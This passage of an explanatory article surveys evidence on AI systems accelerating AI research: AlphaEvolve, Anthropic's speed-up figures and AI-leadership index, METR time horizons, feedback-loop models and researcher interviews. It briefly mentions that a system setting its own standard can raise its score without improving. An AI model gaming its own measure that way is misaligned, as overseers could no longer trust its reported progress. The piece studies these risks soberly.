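Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), lists other gains. A better way of assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing power, and another routine used in language models became up to 32.5 percent faster. Its progress report a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), says that Google now regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. It also says that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, perhaps because Klarna's code had more room for improvement than Google's. The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

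### Fixed goals and changing goals

AlphaEvolve relies on people to define what counts as a better program. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used it spent many months finding the goals and constraints that would steer it toward valid solutions.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) bases its survey of 1,250 papers on the distinction between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves by a fixed external standard, while in open-ended self-improvement it also changes the standard or the method of improvement. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, and AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is also bounded.

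"Bounded" here describes a system's goal, not how much the system can improve. AlphaGo Zero had the fixed goal of winning at Go and still became far better than human players. An open-ended system may also reach a limit.

According to the survey, self-improvement works best where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. A system that sets its own standard can also raise its score without getting any better.

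Chen and colleagues warn that their collection favors recent papers (74 percent of the collection appeared in 2026) and that one person did the classification. They also can't see what AI companies do internally unless the companies publish it.

### Anthropic's figures

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which describes a test the company gives each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

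Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that training a real model would not speed up by this much. The speed-up on this test may also be near its limit. If the starting code used 1 percent of the chip's capacity and no method could get by with fewer calculations, the code could never run more than 100 times as fast as it did at the start. A 52-fold gain would then leave room for less than one more doubling.

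The table compares this result with broader measures of how much AI helps Anthropic.

| What Anthropic measured | Speed-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the small training program, April 2026 | 52 times | Depends on the starting code |
| Code added per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Counts lines, not their value |
| Employees' estimates of their own output with AI, March 2026 | 4 times | Relies on the guesses of 130 people |
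| Pace of AI research as a whole, August 2026 | Less than 2 times | Relies on the company's judgment |

The last row comes from Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026), the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

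Anthropic thinks its employees' estimates were somewhat too high. METR (2026) had criticized a survey in the company's February risk report, partly for its sample size and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The speed-ups get smaller as the measures get broader, which is what bottlenecks would produce. If writing code takes up 40 percent of a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the project still takes 65 percent as long as before, so it goes only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic says it has already met one such bottleneck, because its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

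METR's November estimate that the rate of improvement had doubled doesn't contradict the August report, because the estimate compares Anthropic with its own past and so may include the effect of more computing power.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research organization Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

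According to an Anthropic index, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, but none of the work reached AL5. Anthropic built the index by having its own models rate internal records, such as messages between employees.

This share will have to level off because it can't exceed 100 percent. It rose more than 26-fold in six months, but it can't quadruple from here. A slowdown in the index would therefore not show that AI itself was nearing a ceiling. The index also doesn't measure how good the research is, since Claude could lead a project that turns out to be useless.

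### Choosing what to research

Anthropic says people are still better than Claude at judging which problems matter and which results to trust. If that remains true, people could become the bottleneck in AI self-improvement. The company has two pieces of evidence that Claude is catching up.

In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' method did not work as well on full-scale models.

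Anthropic also selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good decision, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

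OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

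In an outside check, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, but they suggest that an agent can carry out a whole project without producing research that experts accept.

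### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback loop between AI and AI research was getting stronger but did not yet sustain itself. If, for example, each gain in AI once led to another half as large and now leads to one 80 percent as large, a 1 percent improvement would eventually add up to 5 percent instead of 2. The gains would still die out without another source of progress.

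Tadepalli's simulations produced an intelligence explosion about half the time. He says that Cunningham's group focuses on measuring how AI progress as a whole responds to its inputs, while he derives that response from a model of the separate tasks in research. His method requires more assumptions but makes better use of past data. The two findings are compatible, because a loop that does not sustain itself today could do so later. Tadepalli also complains that each company reports different statistics, and that nobody knows whether these are the ones that matter most.

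### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations. The interviewees agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

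The interviewees probably take the idea more seriously than AI researchers in general do. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom had written about self-improving AI or taken part in workshops on related subjects, and only 25 agreed to an interview. They held the interviews in August and September 2025, before Anthropic published the figures above. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use, which would make outside checks even harder.

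### METR's time horizons

The main outside measure of progress in AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails at half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that a company can leave it to work alone for 12 hours. Anthropic says, however, that the trend looks the same at 80 percent reliability. METR also tests only tasks whose results it can score, which excludes much of the work of deciding what to research. It could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which is close to the most it can measure without new tasks.

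Small differences in measurement can also change the apparent trend. On Anthropic's figures, the time horizon doubled every 2.7 months between 2024 and 2025 and every 4 months between 2025 and 2026, so progress seems to have slowed. But METR's revised table from January 2026 puts Sonnet 3.7 at one hour, which changes the doubling times to 3.1 and 3.3 months, or almost steady growth. METR uses many more models than these three to estimate its trend, but anyone looking for the start of a slowdown has to look for changes this small.

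### Why rapid gains don't reveal a ceiling

Anthropic acknowledges that the trends in its measures could turn out to be S-curves but considers this unlikely, writing, "We have not yet seen that curve bend." The lack of a bend so far is weak evidence against an S-curve if the ceiling is still far away.

The record so far fits a future in which time horizons level off as well as one in which they grow forever. Suppose horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work, and would double every four months without that ceiling. At 12 hours, the ceiling would slow growth by only 1.2 percent, adding about a day and a half to the doubling time. Nobody could detect a difference that small, since Tadepalli puts the doubling time at four to seven months. Yet the horizon would reach half its ceiling only about two years later.

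Even a clear slowdown would not by itself show that AI was near a limit that no system can exceed, because a temporary obstacle could look the same. Anthropic points out that progress could stall because of a shortage of chips or electricity, or because today's methods can't produce good research judgment. More power plants could end a shortage of electricity, and new methods could replace today's, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.
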